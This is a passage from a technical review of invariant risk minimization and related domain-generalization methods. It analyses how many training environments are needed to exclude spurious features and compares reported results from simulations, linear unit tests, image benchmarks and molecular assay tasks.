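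With logistic loss, a perfect fit makes the IRMv1 penalty uninformative for another reason. Scaling up a classifier that separates the data sends both the loss and its gradient to zero. If every example has a score of 20 in favour of the correct label, the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the squared gradient about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, whichever features produce the score. Wald and colleagues show formally that the penalty favours large margins on separable data.

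The two-stage algorithm trains one classifier per environment on half of the data and uses the other half to choose the weights for combining them. The combined classifier must have the same average output on positive examples in both environments. Only the two weights remain to be fitted, so this constraint is informative again. When θ₂ = 0, the spurious feature is useless in the second environment, and the constraint gives the first environment's classifier a weight near zero and keeps the second's.

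Wald and colleagues simulated this case with 800 examples in the first environment and 100 in the second. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and four other methods had clearly better worst-case accuracy than ERM. As the dimension d grew, all five reached perfect training accuracy and lost this advantage, while the two-stage algorithm remained robust.

### Guarantees for randomly drawn domains

Two recent papers study how many environments (which they call domains) or how many samples a learner needs, without trying to identify invariant features. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that domains are drawn at random from a population and that one classifier in the class has an error below a threshold, such as 0.3, in all of them. The learner should find a classifier whose error is below a slightly higher threshold in all but a small fraction of domains.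 This nearly worst-case guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average error, because an average of 0.25 could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and only errors in the rest.

The number of domains required depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension, the size of the largest set of domains in which every subset has some classifier that does well on that subset and badly on the rest. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of domains match up to logarithmic factors. The dimension is at most of order D·log(1/α), where D is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers, and α is the gap between the thresholds for doing well and doing badly. For linear classifiers through the origin, D equals the number of dimensions d. With 5 invariant and 95 spurious dimensions, the number of domains is of order 100, close to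 the 96 or 97 that IRM needs.

The similarity is a coincidence, because the guarantee does not require the classifier to exclude spurious features. A classifier that relies on grass satisfies it if cows stand on grass in nearly all domains of the population. The algorithm behind the guarantee minimizes the error in the worst training domain, and Arjovsky and colleagues showed that this amounts to a weighted form of ERM, which keeps spurious features. Similar domains make the problem easier, and the dimension is 1 if all domains are close to each other in a suitable sense, whereas near-identical environments are the hardest case for IRM.

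Zheng bounds the number of samples ERM needs from each domain. The bound concerns the gap between the training loss of the ERM classifier and that of the best classifier for each domain, averaged over domains. For this average gap to be at most ε, each of the E domains should supply at least A/(ε²E) + B/ε samples, where A and B depend on the loss, the confidence level and the complexity of the classifier class. The first term falls as the number of domains grows, but the second does not. With the constants from one of the paper's examples and ε = 0.05, the requirement is about 470 samples per domain for 10 domains, 137 for 100, and at least 100 for any number of domains.

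The bound behind this rule does not hold in general. Its proof assumes that one classifier trained on all domains has a training loss no higher than separate classifiers fitted to each domain, but in fact its loss is at least as high as theirs. Suppose the label equals a binary feature in half of the domains and its opposite in the other half. Any single classifier that uses only this feature is wrong half the time on average, while the best classifier for each domain makes no errors. The gap between these error rates is one half with any amount of data, but the bound shrinks to zero as the data grows. If all domains share one best classifier and the class contains it, the gap is never positive, so the bound holds but sets no minimum sample size.

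Even a correct bound of this type would not help exclude spurious features, because it compares the learner with the best classifier for each domain, and in the Gaussian model that classifier uses the spurious features.

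## Experiments: varying the number of environments in simulations and benchmarks

Simulations can test the threshold of Theorem 5.1 under the theorem's own assumptions, because the experimenter chooses d_s and can add environments one at a time. Collections of real images don't allow this test, because nobody knows how many spurious dimensions they have and they usually come from only a handful of sources.

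### Simulations with a known number of spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues generated data from their own linear-Gaussian model with 3 invariant and 6 spurious dimensions, so by their theorem IRM should start to work at seven environments. They set the parameters so that the invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% in environments like the training ones. The ratio of mean to standard deviation was about five times as high for the spurious features as for the invariant ones (2.88 against 0.58). They trained IRM five times, with new environments each time, and tested it on unseen environments of the same kind and on the same environments with the spurious means reversed.

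With up to six environments, IRM matched ERM. Both were accurate on environments like those in training and failed badly after the reversal. With more than six, IRM's accuracy after the reversal rose sharply, to about that of the optimal invariant predictor. In a few runs, IRM found the invariant solution with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that the spurious solution is then a single point, which the optimizer can easily miss. Another possibility is that the one spurious direction left with six environments is sometimes weak. If the means are drawn as in their simulations for Theorem 5.3, the strength of that direction is the absolute value of a single Gaussian draw, which is less than a quarter of the standard deviation about one time in five.

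IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned, and Rosenfeld and colleagues searched for one setting that worked reasonably well in all five runs. Five runs are also too few to determine whether unequal variances require seven or eight environments, because with seven environments a spurious solution exists only for some combinations of means and variances.

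Chen and colleagues used 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, 1,000 examples per environment and between 3 and 15 environments. Each environment had its own random mean and covariance matrix for the spurious features. Their iterative method had the highest accuracy, ahead of CORAL, which matches feature means and covariances across environments while it trains the classifier. Both needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM. But the ratio of E to d_s never exceeded 0.47. IRM's failure in that range agrees with the theorem, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether IRM would recover at 33 or 34 environments. They also chose the penalty weights and learning rates by test accuracy, and their five repetitions changed the algorithm's random seed but not the dataset.

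In a second test they added a row of 28 noise pixels to the MNIST digits. The average noise depended on the digit in the same way in all 12 training environments, while its covariance differed between them. In the test environments the noise was unrelated to the digit. IRM again had no advantage over ERM. A three-layer network had an accuracy of 56.1% with IRM and 56.0% with ERM, compared with 77.9% with CORAL applied at every layer.

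### Six linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, proposed three small linear problems, each with a scrambled version in which a random rotation mixes all the inputs:

- a regression problem, an enlarged version of the example with X₁, X₂ and Y;
- a cow-and-camel problem, in which the animal determines the label and the background usually matches the animal;
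- a Gaussian problem, which is the linear-Gaussian classification model with equal variances.

The default setting has five invariant and five spurious dimensions and three environments with 10,000 examples each. In the test data, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features between examples, so a model that uses them predicts worse. An "oracle" trained with ERM on shuffled data gives the best achievable result. The table shows the reported errors averaged over the three environments. ANDMask updates the model only in directions where the gradients of most environments have the same sign.

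| Problem, with E = 3 and d_s = 5 | ERM | IRMv1 | ANDMask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Regression, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cow and camel (error rate) | 42% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Gaussian (error rate) | 48% | 49% | 34% | 0% |
| Gaussian, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 47% | 0% |

(The noise variance printed for the Gaussian problem would give the oracle an error rate of 24%, so the runs must have used less noise.)

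Aubin and colleagues then varied E from 2 to 10 with d_s fixed at 5. On the Gaussian problem, IRMv1 approached the oracle at about six environments, which is d_s + 1, whether or not the inputs were scrambled. ANDMask did so only without scrambling. When they fixed E at 3 and increased d_s instead, every method got worse on the Gaussian problem. They chose the hyperparameters by validation error in the training environments, where spurious features still help, which makes the result more convincing than if they had tuned on test data.

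Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 random seeds and found that IRMv1 needed more than six environments to match the oracle. Their method, ISR-Mean, matched it with more than five. ISR-Mean averages the inputs of the positive examples in each environment, finds the directions in which these averages differ between environments, discards those directions, and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. The user must specify the number of invariant dimensions.

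Six environments therefore contain enough information to exclude five spurious dimensions, but IRMv1 does not extract it reliably. The margin for excluding them is again small with the minimum number of environments. By a rough calculation for random means with unit variance, the mean in the least variable spurious direction typically varies by about 0.1 across six environments and 0.25 across ten, compared with 1 in an average direction. An average over 5,000 positive examples has a standard error below 0.005, so ISR-Mean can easily detect a variation of 0.1, but the IRMv1 penalty depends on the square of that variation, which is only 0.01.

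Wang and colleagues also changed the Gaussian problem so that the noise in the spurious features differed between environments. Their second method, ISR-Cov, which compares covariance matrices, then matched the oracle with two environments. The other methods did about as well as before.

By contrast, ERM did better than IRMv1 on the cow-and-camel problem at every number of environments from 2 to 10. Three environments should be plenty for this problem, because the background shifts all five spurious features together and the spurious information therefore lies along a single direction. IRMv1's errors in the three default environments were 43%, 50% and 42%. To the nearest percentage point, a classifier that uses only the background would have the same errors once the backgrounds are shuffled. Aubin and colleagues describe two problems that extra environments do not fix. The invariant features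 are a hundred times smaller than the spurious ones, so using them takes very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. A penalty based on training error may also accept spurious features that fit the training data perfectly.

### Why two or three environments are sometimes enough

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on linear regression problems with ten invariant and ten spurious inputs. They used three environments of 1,000 examples each, with the size of the random variation, e, set to 0.2, 2 and 5. They ran eight versions of the problem, covering every combination of scrambled or unscrambled inputs, the presence or absence of a hidden variable that influences both inputs and label, and two kinds of noise. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight, usually by orders of magnitude. If the number of environments had to exceed the number of spurious inputs,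 the experiment would have needed at least eleven.

Ten is the wrong number to count. In the versions without a hidden variable, the label Y is a single number and the spurious inputs are

X₂ = aY + noise

for some fixed vector a. Rotate X₂ so that its first axis points along a. The first coordinate then contains the label plus noise, and the other nine contain only noise that is independent of the label and of the invariant inputs. Their best coefficient is zero in every environment, so there is nothing to exclude. One direction carries spurious information, and three environments are d_s + 2. Counting the directions that matter in place of the raw dimensions is also the idea behind the effective rank in the bound for DARE.

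This explanation doesn't cover the versions with a hidden variable, because ten hidden dimensions can influence all ten spurious inputs. A second one covers half of them. In four of the eight versions, the noise in the label has standard deviation e and the noise in the spurious inputs has standard deviation 1. The invariant inputs and the label are then both proportional to e, and only the noise in X₂ is not. The IRM constraint says that the average of the prediction times its error is zero, which becomes

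e²·K + ‖b‖² = 0

Here b is the vector of weights on X₂, and K depends on the predictor but not on the environment. Two environments with different e force ‖b‖² = 0. Because ‖b‖² is a sum of squares, this one equation makes every weight in b zero, which removes all the spurious dimensions, however many there are. The argument still holds with a hidden variable if its size is also proportional to e.

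The regression problem of Aubin and colleagues also has this form, which is why, with three environments, IRMv1 came close to the oracle and adding spurious dimensions did not hurt it. Counting directions would not explain this success, because the spurious inputs there depend on five separate components of the label, as many as there are spurious dimensions.

In the other four versions the noise in the label is fixed and the noise in the spurious inputs grows with e. One spurious direction is then no guarantee of success. Yoshida and Slavakis use this model with five invariant and five spurious inputs and all weights equal to 1, so that Y is the sum of the invariant inputs plus noise of variance 1, and each spurious input is Y plus noise of variance e². Consider the predictor

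−0.042·(sum of the invariant inputs) + 0.2·(sum of the spurious inputs)

This predictor equals Y plus an error of variance 0.21e². The product of its prediction and its error averages zero for every e, so it is feasible in every environment of this kind, and adding more of them cannot exclude it. In all the training environments that Yoshida and Slavakis use, e is at most 2, so its squared error is at most 0.84, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor. It therefore achieves a lower value of the exact IRM objective than the invariant predictor does.

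A predictor like this exists whenever the product of the lengths of a and the vector of true weights on the invariant inputs is at least 2. Arjovsky and colleagues drew their weights at random. If both vectors have a squared length of 10, which is typical for ten standard normal entries, the spurious predictor's average squared error over e = 0.2, 2 and 5 is 0.98, almost the same as the invariant predictor's 1. With smaller weights, the invariant predictor has clearly lower error. IRM's success in these versions therefore depends on both the size of the weights and the number of environments.

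Yoshida and Slavakis trained IRMv1 in this model with different sets of environments. In the table, the causal error is the mean squared difference between the weights on the invariant inputs and their true value of 1, and the non-causal error is the mean square of the weights on the spurious inputs.

| Values of e in training | Number of environments | Causal error | Non-causal error |
|---|---|---|---|
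| 0.2, 2 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2, 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 5 | 1.18 | 0.57 |

Five environments close together did worse than two far apart. The averages come from three random seeds, and in the first row the standard deviation of the causal error, 0.84, is larger than the average error. The objective alone doesn't explain the size of the errors. The spurious predictor above has a non-causal error of only 0.04, so training evidently stopped at a different predictor.

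Colored MNIST is consistent with the environment count because, although its images have hundreds of pixels, the only spurious variable is the colour, and there are two training environments. In the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM had 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM had 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% limit for predictors based on the digit alone.

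### Image benchmarks with a few domains

Benchmarks of real images usually have about four sources, called domains. Researchers hold out one for testing and train on the others. The 2022 paper that introduced DARE compared linear predictors on frozen features, which come from a network that is not trained further. One of its datasets was Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. With each style held out in turn, ERM had accuracies of 61.4%, 52.1%, 74.6% and 75.8%, and IRM had 62.1%, 53.2%, 75.2% and 77.3%. IRM was more accurate on all four styles, by one percentage point on average.

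This comparison is close to the linear theory because both predictors are linear in the same features, but it provides little evidence about the threshold. In the equal-variance model, three training environments can exclude at most two spurious dimensions, and the features of a large network may differ between styles in many more directions. That would explain a near tie, but so would pictures with no spurious correlation that reverses in the held-out style, or a λ too small to matter.

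Yoshida and Slavakis ran a more recent comparison in 2025, using three seeds and ResNet-18, a standard image network. They tested on the art paintings in PACS, which also contains photos, cartoons and sketches, and on one held-out collection of the four photo collections in VLCS. Colored FashionMNIST is like Colored MNIST but with pictures of clothing. Bayesian IRM is the method of Lin and colleagues. The extrapolated version of IRMv1 is the variant of their method that penalizes differences between the environments' penalties.

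| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1, extrapolated | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |

The invariance methods gain 34 to 47 points on the two artificially coloured datasets but show no consistent gain on the two natural ones. Calibration follows the same pattern. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reduces the expected calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 57.9 to 10.4 percentage points. On PACS, the error is 14.7 points for IRMv1 and 12.8 for ERM.

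Part of this contrast comes from the setup. Yoshida and Slavakis set λ to 1,000,000 on the coloured datasets but to 1 on PACS and VLCS, where the penalty has little influence and IRMv1 should behave much like ERM. They also chose the remaining settings using test-domain data for the coloured datasets and training-domain data for PACS and VLCS. The coloured results thus show what the methods can do with one strong spurious variable and helpful tuning, while the PACS and VLCS results hardly test the invariance constraint.

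Wang and colleagues applied their methods to three datasets with a known spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They used each value of the attribute as an environment, giving two environments, and refitted only the last layer of a trained network. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

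| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | ERM, then ISR-Mean | ERM, then ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the attribute) | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI (text, with negation words as the attribute) | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

These are large gains with two environments, but the environment labels already reveal the spurious attribute, which hospital or country labels would not do. Group DRO uses the same information to minimize the loss of the worst group. A network trained with it had a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds, and ISR-Cov raised that only to 91.0%.

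### A 2026 comparison with risk extrapolation and calibration

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, compare ERM with IRM, a form of REx, and a calibration penalty based on the work of Wald and colleagues. They add a random-intercept model, in which each environment shifts the prediction by its own random amount. The model estimates the typical size of these shifts and averages over them when predicting for a new environment.

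The threshold assumes that the environment affects the label only through the invariant features, which can fail in practice. If hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis, no representation has the same relation to the label everywhere, so IRM cannot find one however many environments it trains on. In a simulation where the environment acts directly on the label, the average risk of ERM, IRM and REx moved further from the optimum as this direct effect grew, and IRM did worst. A random-intercept model stayed close to the optimum when its assumed form was correct.

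The table shows their results on four tasks of predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test. Each environment is a group of molecules with the same core structure. The standard deviations over repeated runs are in brackets.

| Accuracy | Assay 588342 | Assay 686979 | Assay 504332 | Assay 686978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.810 (0.188) | 0.790 (0.036) | 0.649 (0.252) | 0.654 (0.204) |
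| IRM | 0.862 (0.070) | 0.721 (0.151) | 0.653 (0.186) | 0.727 (0.030) |
| REx | 0.806 (0.163) | 0.721 (0.158) | 0.663 (0.231) | 0.693 (0.079) |
| Calibration penalty | 0.884 (0.031) | 0.732 (0.092) | 0.728 (0.219) | 0.725 (0.045) |
| Random intercepts | 0.908 (0.007) | 0.828 (0.000) | 0.866 (0.000) | 0.771 (0.002) |

Of the three invariance methods, IRM and the calibration penalty each beat ERM on three of the four assays and do worse on the fourth, while REx beats it on two. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs of the same method.

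The random-intercept model has the highest accuracy on all four assays, but accuracy is a weak measure here because inactive molecules may greatly outnumber active ones. On two assays, its accuracy is identical to three decimals in every run, as it would be if the model predicted that every molecule was inactive. It also has lower log loss and calibration error on all four assays, although a model that always predicted the overall share of active molecules could do fairly well on those measures too.

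Slavutsky and Blei also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours and each hospital is an environment. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss of the five methods on the held-out hospitals. The set of training hospitals was fixed, so the experiment compares methods at one value of E. Varying E would mean adding or removing whole hospitals, which would also change the amount of data and the mix of patients.
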